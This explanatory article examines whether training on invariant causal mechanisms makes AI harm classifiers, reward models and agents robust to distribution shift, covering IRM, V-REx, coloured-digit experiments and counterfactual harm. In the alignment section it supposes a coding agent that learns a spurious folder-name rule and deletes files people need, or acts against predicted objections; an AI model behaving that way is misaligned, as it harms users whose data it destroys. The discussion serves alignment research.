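# Can learning invariant causal mechanisms make harm avoidance robust to distribution shift?

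## Harm judgements, distribution shift and causal mechanisms

A harm judgement is an AI system's output on whether, or how much, a text, a request or an action is harmful. Developers train systems to make these judgements on data from one set of conditions, but people may use them on a different website, in another language or two years later. A difference between the data a system learned from and the data it encounters in use is called a distribution shift, and it can make a system that performed well perform badly, even if the system itself hasn't changed. One proposal, based on the theory of causation, is to train the system on relations that stay the same across many settings. Its supporters expect the system to learn what actually makes things harmful, which should still hold in new settings. Researchers disagree about whether this works, and about whether it could work for social harm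 at all.

Three kinds of system recur in this research: classifiers, reward models and agents. A classifier reads a text and returns a label or a score, which a website can use to hide a comment or send it to a person for review. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports that Perspective API, a comment classifier from a subsidiary of Google's parent company, processed 500 million requests a day in 2021. A reward model is trained on human comparisons of answers to predict which ones people prefer. A language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, so an error in the reward model carries over into the language model's behaviour. An agent chooses actions, such as running commands on someone's computer. In the coding agent Claude Code, a classifier checks each action and blocks the ones that look harmful, as *Running auto mode in production*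 (Vorwerck, 2026) explains. Judging a command is harder than judging a comment in one respect, because the comment is already there to read, while the damage from the command has to be predicted before it happens.

Performance can fall steeply under a shift. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a team's entry in a text-analysis contest, a safety classifier built on the multilingual model XLM-RoBERTa. The classifier scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the contest's test data. Because the validation data resembled the training data, the team could not foresee the drop from the validation score. According to the team, choosing models by that score also contributed to the drop, because it favours models that rely on features that stop working after the shift.

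### Two forums and a third

Suppose a moderator labels comments on online forums as harmful or harmless, and half the comments are harmful. A model predicting the labels can use two cues: whether the comment contains a threat, and whether it mentions a certain minority group. A cue agrees with the label when it is present in a harmful comment or absent from a harmless one. The threat cue agrees with the label 75% of the time in every forum. The mention cue agrees 90% of the time in forum A, where hostile members post about the group constantly, and 80% of the time in forum B. In a new forum, where most members belong to the group and bring it up in friendly conversation, the mention cue agrees only 10% of the time. Among comments with the same label, the two cues are independent.

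The invented forums follow the design of an experiment in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019), which used the same percentages with handwritten digits. The digits' shape corresponded to the threat and their colour to the mention. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (Adragna, Madras and colleagues, 2020) then applied the 90, 80 and 10 per cent to real comments from news sites.

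Out of 1,000 comments in each forum, the cues fare as follows.

| | Forum A | Forum B | New forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues agree with the label | 675 | 600 | 75 |
| Only the threat agrees | 75 | 150 | 675 |
| Only the mention agrees | 225 | 200 | 25 |
| Neither agrees | 25 | 50 | 225 |
| Score of a model that follows the threat | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Score of a model that follows the mention | 90% | 80% | 10% |

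Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average error on the pooled training data, here the comments from A and B. The two cues point different ways in 650 of the 2,000 comments. The mention is right in 425 of these and the threat in 225, so the model with the lowest error always follows the mention, whatever else the comment contains. (A threat multiplies the odds of harm by 3, since 75 to 25 is 3 to 1, while a mention multiplies them by about 5.7, since its pooled record is 85 to 15.) This model scores 85% in training but 10% in the new forum, far worse than the 50% expected from a coin flip. A model that uses only content scores 75% in A, B and the new forum.

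The training worked correctly, because following the mention is the best rule for the pooled data and for forums A and B separately. When Arjovsky and colleagues ran ordinary training on their coloured digits, accuracy was 87.4% in training and 17.1% in the test, not far from the 85% and 10% given by the arithmetic.

Each forum is an environment, meaning a setting that supplies data. A hospital, a country or a prompt format can also be an environment. The mention is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label changes between environments. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) treats answer length and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) as spurious features in reward models. An invariant predictor is optimal in every environment at once, but only among models that use the same features.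 In forum A, for example, the mention predicts the label better than the content-only model does. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the contrast in terms of probabilities. The chance of each label given the invariant feature is the same in every environment, while the chance given the spurious feature varies. In the forums, a threatening comment is harmful 75% of the time everywhere, but a comment that mentions the group is harmful 90%, 80% or 10% of the time, depending on the forum.

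Commercial classifiers show signs of the same weakness. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five moderation services and found that they often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although only half were toxic. This was an extreme case, from the weakest of the five services on a partly machine-written collection. But accuracy also varied widely for better services. Perspective API got 87.8% right on a collection of news-site comments and 61.6% right on the partly machine-written one. The collections differ in style, length, how explicit the hate is, and what annotators counted as hate speech, so the drop alone doesn't show which kind of shift caused it.

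### What changes when data change

Let p(x, y) be how often input x occurs with label y. It equals p(x), how often the input occurs, times p(y | x), how likely the label is given that input. It also equals p(y) times p(x | y). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts shifts by which of these factors changes.

An input shift, or covariate shift, changes p(x) but not p(y | x), while a label-frequency shift, or label shift, changes p(y) but not p(x | y). The two can look alike but call for opposite responses. For example, a model that relies on the threat cue might be moved to a calmer forum. If "calmer" means that only 10% of comments contain threats, and the moderator judges each threat as before, then a threatening comment is still harmful 75% of the time. If it means that only 10% of comments are harmful, and harmful and harmless comments read as they did before,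 then threats still appear in 75% of harmful comments and 25% of harmless ones. Because harmless comments now far outnumber harmful ones, a threatening comment is harmful only 25% of the time, and a model that flags it will usually be wrong.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argues that which of these to expect depends on the direction of causation. If the label is an effect of the text, because a moderator reads the comment and then decides, p(y | x) describes a mechanism, and there is no reason to expect it to change when the inputs do. If the label is a cause of the text, because it records the author's intention to hurt someone, then p(x | y) is the mechanism, and p(y | x) changes whenever the label frequencies do. A "harmful" label can record either the moderator's decision or the author's intention, and datasets do not always make clear which.

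A mechanism shift changes the rule that links causes to the label. This and closely related shifts are usually called "concept shift" or "concept drift". Suppose the next forum is for players of a war game, and its moderators count a threat as harmful only when it names a real person. A content-only model trained on forums A and B will misjudge a lot of banter there, and no amount of extra data from A and B would prevent this. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) makes the general point that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the function from inputs to labels.

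*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) reports something like this in practice. When Roblox, a gaming platform, tested existing safety classifiers against its own finer-grained list of harms, some scored below 30% on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. Both the texts and the rules were new, so mechanism shift may not explain the whole drop. One response is to supply the rule when the model is used instead of building it in. The classifiers in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take the developer's written policy as input, so a change of rule becomes a change of input, at least where someone can write the rule down.

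The original forum example doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. The moderator still applies the same rule, but p(y | x) has changed. The odds that a comment with both a threat and a mention is harmful are 27 to 1 in forum A and 1 to 3 in the new forum. On a purely statistical definition, this looks like a concept shift.

### Structural causal models

Telling those cases apart takes a description of how the data come about. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each of which gets its value from a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, write this as Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ), where PAᵢ stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of Xᵢ, and Uᵢ for the noise. The function, by which the direct causes produce the variable, is a causal mechanism. For the forums the model has three lines:

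- Threat := the result of a fair coin toss
- Label := same as Threat, reversed with probability 1/4
- Mention := same as Label, reversed with probability q

Between the forums only q changes: 1/10 in A, 1/5 in B, 9/10 in the new one. The second line, which is the moderator's rule together with the moderator's inconsistency, stays put. (The third line is a simplification. No verdict puts words into a comment after the fact, and the arrow from label to mention stands in for whatever makes harmful comments in a given forum mention the group.)

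On this view, any distribution shift is a change in one or more mechanisms, and Schölkopf and colleagues conjecture that small shifts usually change only a few. In their example, weather stations in Austria and Switzerland have different spreads of altitude, but altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both countries, so a rule for predicting temperature from altitude should carry over. A rule for predicting altitude from temperature is not robust in this way, because it depends on how many high stations the country has.

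A variable's distribution, given all its direct causes, stays the same however the other variables shift, as long as the variable's own mechanism does not shift, as *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-stable Learning Algorithms* (2019) states. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise restrict their theory to environments in which the expected label, given its causes, does not change. The 2012 paper by Schölkopf and colleagues illustrates the condition with gene splicing, where the cell's basic machinery may work in much the same way across species whose genomes differ. It is far from obvious that a panel of moderators judges harm in a similarly stable way.

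A predictor can also be stable without being a cause. If angry people everywhere typed more exclamation marks, the marks would predict harm in every forum without causing any of it. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) allows predictors to be causes of the target, effects of it, or variables that merely share a cause with it. Its method looks for whichever subset has a constant relation to the target.

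### Three questions and three positions

Arguments about invariance and harm often conflate several questions, the most basic of which is whether harm has a stable mechanism at all. In the forum example it does, because the second line of the model assumes one, but that doesn't establish that harm has one in the real world. "Mechanism of harm" can also mean either how an act injures someone or how people come to call it harmful. A poison works the same way in every country, but whether a word counts as a slur depends on who says it to whom. Training data usually records what people call harmful. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), for instance, acknowledges that its classifier inherits the label noise and policy assumptions of its training data.

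Even if a stable mechanism exists, the available data may not reveal it. With comments from forum A alone, both cues predict the label, the mention predicts it better, and nothing shows that the mention is the one that will fail. Adding forum B helps, because the mention's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% while the threat's stays at 75%. If the mention had also been 90% accurate in forum B, adding that forum would not have helped. This is a problem of identifiability, which means whether the data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one answer.

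Even a perfect method for learning the mechanism might not beat ordinary training. In any new forum, the mention-following model's accuracy equals the rate at which the mention agrees with the label, so the content-only model is more accurate only where that rate is below 75%. In a forum where it is 85%, the model from ordinary training would be ten points more accurate without having learned anything about harm. Ordinary training can also learn the content rule if the data are varied enough. With the new forum added to the pool, the threat gives the right label in 900 of the 1,350 comments on which the cues differ. Actual methods are also imperfect. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* showed that invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features on which a single classifier is optimal in every training environment, can in its practical form miss even simple invariances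 and generalise worse than ordinary training.

Researchers hold three positions on these questions. The first is that harm judgements rest on causal relations that persist across settings, and that training for invariance across environments can find those relations and make the judgements robust. The second is that ordinary training on enough varied data does as well or better, whether or not a stable mechanism exists. The third is that social harm has no fixed mechanism to learn, because what counts as harmful varies with the community, the speaker and the surrounding political institutions. Hartmann and colleagues observe this variation in hate speech.

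## The case for learning what stays stable across environments

The case for invariance rests on two claims. The older one is that a prediction made from a variable's direct causes keeps working when other parts of the system change. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) traces this claim to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The newer one is that if a prediction keeps working across enough different settings, that is evidence that it rests on causes. If the newer claim is right, training can find what makes a comment harmful by comparing forums, without anyone specifying it in advance.

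Developers usually pool the data from all their sources and shuffle them, which discards the comparison between sources. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people, not nature, shuffle data. Once the comments from forums A and B are mixed, the data no longer show that the mention of the minority group was a better guide to harm in A than in B.

### Searching for causes by their stability

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned the newer claim into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction. It needs a list of candidate features and data sorted by environment. It assumes that the label depends on its direct causes through the same function, with the same noise distribution, in every environment. The features may differ between environments in any way, and the researcher doesn't have to know which ones changed or why,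 but the environment must not affect the label directly. A moderator who is stricter in one forum than in another would break this assumption.

Peters and colleagues applied the test to data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene varied more in the knockout experiments than in undisturbed cells, so its distribution was clearly not stable. Once they took the activity of a second gene into account, the remaining difference was no longer significant, so the second gene stayed on the list of possible causes of the first.

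The full procedure has three steps:

1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, test whether the label's distribution given those features is the same in all environments.
2. Throw out the subsets that fail.
3. Keep only the features that appear in every subset that is left.

The third step is needed because several subsets can pass, and the data don't show which of them is the set of direct causes. If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the set of direct causes passes at least 95% of the time. When it passes, any feature common to all the passing subsets must be a direct cause, so the chance of naming even one false cause is at most 5%.

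The forums from the previous section give four subsets to test. The table shows how likely a comment is to be harmful when it contains the listed cues, both as a percentage and as log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds).

| Cues used | Forum A | Forum B | Log-odds in A | Log-odds in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Threat | 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Mention | 90% | 80% | 2.20 | 1.39 |
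| Threat and mention | 96% | 92% | 3.30 | 2.48 |

With enough comments, the procedure rejects the mention, both alone and together with the threat. It accepts the threat alone, but it also accepts the empty subset, because half the comments are harmful in both forums. These two subsets share no features, so the procedure identifies no causes. To identify the threat, it needs forums that differ in how often threats occur. If only 30% of the comments in forum B contained threats, 40% of its comments would be harmful, so the procedure would reject the empty subset and accept only the threat.

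The procedure is deliberately cautious. With a single environment it always identifies no causes, and adding environments can only add to the causes that the data can identify. But a procedure that often returns no answer makes a poor classifier. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* keeps the tests but changes the last step, picking the subset with the lowest error on held-out data from among those that pass. In forums A and B as they stand, that subset contains only the threat.

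### The worst-case guarantee

Even someone who knew the causes might want to use the mention as well, since it improves predictions in both training forums. The argument against doing so is about the worst case. Bühlmann states it for linear models, where b is the list of weights on the features X, Y is the outcome, and F is a set of environments:

arg min over b of [ max over e in F of E(Yᵉ − Xᵉb)² ] = the causal weights

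The weights with the smallest worst-case error are the ones that describe how the direct causes produce the outcome. The set F contains every environment that doesn't act directly on the outcome or change the mechanism that leads from the features to the outcome. The data must also include all the direct causes.

*Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) gives a short argument for why this holds. Any other predictor must differ from the causal predictor on at least one combination of feature values. In an environment where every case has that combination, the causal predictor's error still comes only from noise, as it does everywhere else, while the other predictor's error comes from both the noise and the difference between the two predictions.

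An environment that odd may never occur, but a much more ordinary one is enough. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) prove in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that the causal predictor has the smallest worst-case error as soon as the possible environments include one where the features carry no information about the noise in the outcome. For the moderator, that would be a forum where people mention the group at random, whether or not their comments are harmful. The mention doesn't help prediction there, so no model can get more than 75% right. The content-only model gets 75% right in every environment, so no model can have a better worst case.

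The guarantee holds only for environments inside F, and the training data can't show whether a future forum is inside F. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* acknowledges that researchers can test whether a relation is stable across the training environments but must assume that it is stable in the new one. The paper also expresses doubt that any interesting guarantee is possible without an assumption of that kind. The war-game forum has a different rule for threats, which puts it outside F, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

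The guarantee also doesn't extend to every stable feature. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that a model using only some of the features with a stable relation to the label can have better worst-case performance than one using all of them, causal or not.

### What the guarantee costs when shifts are mild

In exchange for a better worst case, the content-only model is less accurate in every forum that resembles the training data, by 15 percentage points in forum A and 5 in forum B. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, think this loss is often too large. They argue that shifts in practice are seldom arbitrarily large, and that a predictor built to survive any shift will do worse than necessary under the moderate ones that occur.

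Their alternative lets the developer choose how much protection to buy. It splits each prediction error into the part that the environment explains and the part it doesn't (the variable that records the environment is the "anchor"), and then minimises

E(unexplained part)² + γ · E(explained part)²

With γ = 1, this is ordinary least-squares regression. Larger values of γ penalize errors that differ systematically between environments, which protects against larger shifts. Under further assumptions, the weights approach the causal ones as γ grows without limit.

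It is hard to know how large the shifts will be. Christiansen and colleagues show that if a predictor is designed for a given range of shifts, its worst-case performance is at least as good as the causal predictor's within that range but can be worse outside it. A developer who is sure that the mention will stay above the 75% break-even rate in every future forum should use it, but the friendly forum shows how serious a mistake can be.

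A developer might also care about average performance. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* compares the average error of training on pooled data with that of using only the stable features, in a linear model where one feature is an effect of the outcome. The strength of that effect varies at random between environments. If it is centred on zero, so that the feature points the wrong way about as often as the right way, training on the pooled data never does better on average than using the stable features. If it is centred elsewhere, using the stable features is guaranteed to do better only if the strength varies enough between environments. A cue such as mentioning a group may well point towards harm more often than away from it, because hostile comments about a group have to refer to it somehow. The case for using stable features in harm judgements is therefore weaker for average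 performance than for worst cases, and how much this matters depends on whether one disastrous forum is worse than many slightly less accurate ones.

### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction works on variables that someone has already defined, but a comment is a string of words with no variable for "contains a threat". The method also searches through subsets of features, and the number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so 20 features give more than a million. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimization (IRM) to learn the features and the predictor at the same time. They modeled it on scientific laws. An apple and a planet look nothing alike, but they obey the same equation when described in the right variables, which is a good reason to expect the equation to hold elsewhere.

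Let Φ be the part of the model that turns a text into features, w the classifier that turns features into a prediction, and Rᵉ the average error, or risk, in environment e. IRM solves a problem with two levels:

minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every training environment e

The upper level optimizes for good predictions, while the lower level constrains the features so that the same classifier is best in every environment. Someone who kept the features but retrained the classifier on forum A alone, or on forum B alone, would therefore get the same classifier.

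The log-odds in the table show which features satisfy this. Under the usual training loss, the best score for a comment is its log-odds of being harmful. For a predictor that uses only the mention, the best score is 2.20 in forum A and 1.39 in forum B. No single classifier is best in both, so the mention fails. Using both cues fails for the same reason, since the best scores are 3.30 and 2.48. A predictor that uses only the content passes because its best score is 1.10 in both forums. A predictor that uses no features also passes, but its predictions are worse than the content-only predictor's, so the upper level rules it out. IRM therefore gets a useful answer from the two original forums, which invariant causal prediction did not.

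Solving the problem in this form takes a lot of computation, since every constraint contains its own optimisation. To reach a practical version, IRMv1, Arjovsky and colleagues first replace the constraints with a penalty for how far w is from being the best classifier in each environment. The slope of the error measures this better than the distance between w and that best classifier. If w is already the best classifier in an environment, a tiny change to w doesn't reduce the error there, so the slope is zero. A penalty based on distance fails when Φ shrinks a spurious feature towards zero. The best classifier compensates with an ever larger weight, so the penalty jumps at exactly the point where the feature disappears and the penalty should be zero.

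One redundancy remains. Doubling the features and halving the classifier leaves every prediction the same, so training could shrink the penalty by rescaling alone. The solution is to fix w at the number 1 and let Φ produce the final score by itself. This gives

minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ], with the slope ∇_w taken at w = 1

Multiplying all the scores by a number slightly above 1 makes the model more confident, and multiplying by a number slightly below 1 makes it less confident. The penalty is zero when neither change would reduce the error in any environment. The constant λ sets the penalty's weight, and λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

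On the pooled forums, the best mention-only model gives a score of 1.73 to a comment with the mention and −1.73 to one without. These scores are too close to zero for forum A and too far from zero for forum B. The slopes are −0.087 for forum A and +0.087 for forum B, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. The content-only model has a penalty of zero but a higher training loss, 1.12 against 0.85 summed over the two forums. IRMv1 therefore selects the content-only model over the mention-only model, which relies on the unstable cue, only if λ is above about 19.

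A classifier that is best in every training environment might still fail in a new one. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments carries over to all the others, provided the training environments are varied enough and their number grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A language model would have far too many parameters to meet that requirement. They had no corresponding theorem for nonlinear models, but in their experiments two environments were often enough. However, the practical version of their method can miss even simple invariances.

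### Equal errors instead of equal classifiers

A simpler idea is to minimise the error in whichever training environment is worst. It doesn't help with the forums, because the mention has a lower error than the threat in both A and B. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this method amounts to ordinary training with different weights on the environments. It protects against mixtures of the environments seen in training, but the friendly forum isn't a mixture of A and B.

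*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) looks at the same errors and draws a different lesson. The mention's error doubled from 10% in A to 20% in B, and a bigger shift in the same direction could make it much larger still. The threat's error didn't move. The method, V-REx, therefore penalises differences between the errors:

minimise: β · Var(R₁, …, Rₘ) + Σₑ Rₑ

Here R₁ to Rₘ are the errors in the m training environments, and β sets the weight of the penalty. With β = 0 this is again ordinary training. If we measure error as the share of wrong answers, the variance is 0.0025 for the mention and zero for the threat, and V-REx selects the threat over the mention when β is above 80. V-REx is designed to give up accuracy that depends on the environment, so this choice raises the error in forum A from 10% to 25%.

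Equal errors across environments can be enough to identify the causes. The paper proves this for cases where the features include all the direct causes, the environments differ only through changes to the features, and prediction is equally hard for every kind of input. In a linear model, three different interventions on each feature are enough, because any wrong set of weights can equalise the errors only by satisfying a quadratic equation, which has at most two solutions.

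The condition about difficulty is hard to meet for harm judgements. Suppose one forum has many borderline comments, full of sarcasm and in-jokes, on which even the best possible model often errs. Its error will be higher there even though no cue has changed its meaning. V-REx penalises this difference like any other, so it may make the model worse in the easy forum to even out the errors. IRM doesn't have this problem, because the same classifier can be the best one in both an easy forum and a hard one. But V-REx works better when the mix of inputs changes along with the spurious cue. It beat IRM in all three variants of the coloured-digit task (described below) in which the frequencies of the digits or colours also differed between environments.

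### The coloured digits

The forum example copies the experiment used to argue for IRM in 2019, which was based on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, then reversed a quarter of the labels at random, so that a model reading the shape perfectly could get only 75% right. They coloured each digit red or green, with the colour matching the label at the same rates as the mention does in the two training forums and the new one. They trained small neural networks on the two training environments, repeating each run ten times. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* later added its own methods to the comparison, using the same settings.

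| Training method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Smallest worst-case training error | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM was about 17 points less accurate than standard training in the training environments, but about 50 points more accurate in the test. It came within about six points of a network trained on images without colour, although nothing in its training specified that colour should be ignored. It needed only two training environments to do this, even though colour predicted the label better than digit shape in both.

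The result was impressive, but it answered a narrow question. The researchers had built in a stable feature and a spurious one, divided the data into environments that exposed the difference, and kept the labelling rule fixed. Like the forum example, the experiment can't show whether harm has a stable mechanism. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* also notes that some of the results in its comparison came from settings tuned on the test set, which a developer facing an unknown forum doesn't have. When the researchers had to choose settings using only the training environments, IRM and V-REx lost their lead over ordinary training even on coloured digits.

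### Why alignment researchers took an interest

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It studies failures such as goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal, one that coincided with the intended goal during training.

Suppose developers train a coding agent to clean up old files, with a penalty whenever it deletes something people need. In the training data, the needed files are always in folders called "production". An agent that checks whether anyone uses a file before deleting it earns full reward, but so does an agent that stays out of folders with that name. At a company that keeps its needed files somewhere else, the second agent will efficiently delete them. Fixing the reward wouldn't have helped, because it was correct every time, and neither would more training at companies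 that use the same folder name.

This is the forum problem again, with the folder name in place of the mention, and it shows why invariance looked like a remedy. If the training data came from companies with different habits, avoiding "production" would work well at some and badly at others, while checking for users would work about equally well at all. A penalty on uneven performance across companies would therefore count against the folder rule, even if that rule earned more reward on average. Arjovsky and colleagues suggested treating different episodes of an agent's training as environments.

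The early evidence on agents is limited but favourable. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports tests on simulated robots with spurious features added to their observations. On two tasks, one of which was walking, agents trained with V-REx outperformed agents trained with IRM or in the ordinary way. The intended goal stayed the same throughout, so the tests covered agents being misled by observations but not agents acquiring a different goal.

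Some alignment researchers have proposed going further by applying causal representation learning to human preferences. Causal representation learning, which Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues set out in 2021, aims to recover high-level causal variables from raw data such as pixels or text. Instead of a single score for how much people would like an outcome, the system would learn a structural causal model of what their approval depends on. The rest of the system could remain an ordinary neural network. The causal model would show which features the data had not yet separated, and the system could then ask people for demonstrations in situations designed to separate them. In the example, it might ask what to do with a needed file outside "production". In a new setting, the parts of the model whose mechanisms had not changed would carry over, and a small amount of new data might be enough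 to correct the rest.

The suggested first tests were small simulated worlds in which the system can observe everything except what the person wants. Even these would be difficult. Learning causal relations is hard when the variables are known, and harder when the system has to discover them. The identifiability problem also remains wherever the folder name and the need for the files coincide in all the data. And a good model of human preferences would not by itself make an agent act on them. The coding agent could correctly predict that people would object to a deletion and still go ahead with it, if training had taught it to base its choices on something else.

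## The case that avoiding harm requires counterfactual reasoning

Invariance methods try to find features that predict harm in the same way everywhere. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that an agent also needs counterfactual reasoning, because whether its action harmed someone depends on what would have happened otherwise. If a patient dies after taking a drug, the drug may have killed them, or the disease may have. Records of actions and outcomes are often not enough to answer such counterfactual questions.

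### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, who are allergic to it. Both treatments therefore have an 80% recovery rate. The table shows what happens to 100 patients on each treatment, assuming that the allergy, resistance to treatment 1 and the ability to survive the disease untreated are independent of one another.

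| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

Of every 100 patients it treats, treatment 2 kills 10 who would have recovered without it, while treatment 1 kills nobody. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason, though they cite no data. An agent that compares only recovery rates has no reason to prefer either treatment, because the rates are equal.

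To capture the difference, they start from the counterfactual comparative account, which they describe as the most widely accepted definition of harm in philosophy. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Richens and colleagues make "without it" precise by comparing the action with a chosen default action, such as no treatment, a placebo or the standard clinical policy. Let a be the action, ā the default, x the context, y the actual outcome, and U the person's utility (a number for how good the result is for them). The harm is

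h(a, x, y) = Σ over y* of P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The first factor is the probability, given what actually happened, that the default would have led to outcome y*. The second is how much better off the person would have been with y*, or zero if they would have been no better off. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm of an action. If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is the chance that a patient dies on the treatment and would have recovered on the default. If the default is no treatment, it is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

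Expected benefit has the same formula with gains in place of losses. Benefit minus harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default, which here is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm in exchange for the same amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues change this rate of exchange with a harm-penalised utility:

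V(a, x, y) = U(a, x, y) − λ · h(a, x, y)

The constant λ is the agent's harm aversion. With λ = 1, the agent requires two units of benefit for every unit of harm, and it prefers treatment 1 by 0.8 to 0.7.

Penalising risk doesn't have the same effect. Suppose an AI assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment and return the original $80. An agent that penalises variance never makes the clever trade, however its penalty is set, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment. An agent that penalises harm never cancels, and it makes the trade once λ is above about 12. (Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so a small penalty on harm doesn't make an agent cautious.)

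### Why a better reward does not solve the problem

A developer might try to build the doctors' preference into the reward, for example by penalizing a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1. Richens and colleagues call such a reward a factual objective because it depends only on the context, the action and the outcome. Ordinary rewards and scores from human feedback are also factual.

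They call an action strictly harmful if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if an agent can maximise it while taking such an action. Three of their theorems concern shifts that change how actions lead to outcomes:

- **Theorem 2.** The harm-penalised utility is never strictly harmful in any environment, for any λ above zero.
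- **Theorem 3.** The person's own utility is strictly harmful after some shift, if the default and at least one other action overlap in utility. Two actions overlap when the best outcome of each is better than the worst outcome of the other.
- **Theorem 4.** Every factual objective is strictly harmful after some shift, if the default and at least two other actions overlap in this way.

The overlap condition is mild. It would fail for a patient who preferred dying with treatment to surviving without it.

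Two imaginary hospitals show how the proof of Theorem 4 works. In the north hospital, the treatments have the effects in the table. In the south hospital, the effects are swapped, so treatment 1 kills 10 patients who would have recovered untreated and treatment 2 kills none. Both hospitals have the same recovery rates, 50% without treatment and 80% with either treatment. A factual objective therefore gives each treatment the same score in both hospitals. If treatment 1 scores higher, the agent does needless harm in the south, and if treatment 2 does, in the north. Retraining the agent after a move from north to south would not help, because the new data would look like the old data.

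The theorems show that a bad shift exists, but not that it is likely. An agent that maximises the patient's own utility is strictly harmful only when options tie exactly. If a treatment had an 80.1% recovery rate, for example, no alternative would be equally good. In the proof of Theorem 4, the agent must also choose between options other than the default. An objective that always scored the default highest would never be harmful, since the default does no harm compared with itself, but an agent trained on it would never cure anyone.

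Near-ties may matter more in practice. Richens and colleagues tested their approach on a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic aripiprazole. Other researchers had fitted the model to data from randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average improvement in symptoms was 19.3 mg a day. Compared with that dose, a lower one reduced expected harm, measured against taking no drug, by 90% and the average improvement by only 2%.

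These percentages make the gain look larger than it is. With the paper's formula and parameters, the expected harm at the best dose is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, while the average improvement is about 10 points. This is why even λ = 100 lowers the dose only to 17.3 mg. The calculation also leaves out side effects. No trial can observe the same patient on and off the drug at once, so the harm figure depends on the model's assumptions about how responses vary.

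The same model gives a more realistic example of a factual objective failing. An agent that penalises variance also chooses lower doses at first. But if the environment shifts so that untreated patients vary widely and higher doses reduce the variation, then according to Richens and colleagues the agent chooses doses that do more harm and less good than the dose with the best average effect.

### Knowing which hospital you are in

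These theorems support giving agents a counterfactual objective, not invariance training. Invariance methods are meant to work without retraining when the mechanism behind the label stays the same, whereas the theorems concern changes to the mechanism behind the outcome and hold even after retraining. IRM and V-REx also learn from factual data, which is identical in the two hospitals, so either method would learn the same thing in both.

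That proposal is demanding because Theorem 2 assumes that the agent knows the structural causal model of whatever environment it is in, including the one after the shift. The proof is then short, since an action with as much utility as the chosen action and less harm would have a higher penalised utility. But the theorem in effect compares an agent that knows which hospital it is in with agents that don't.

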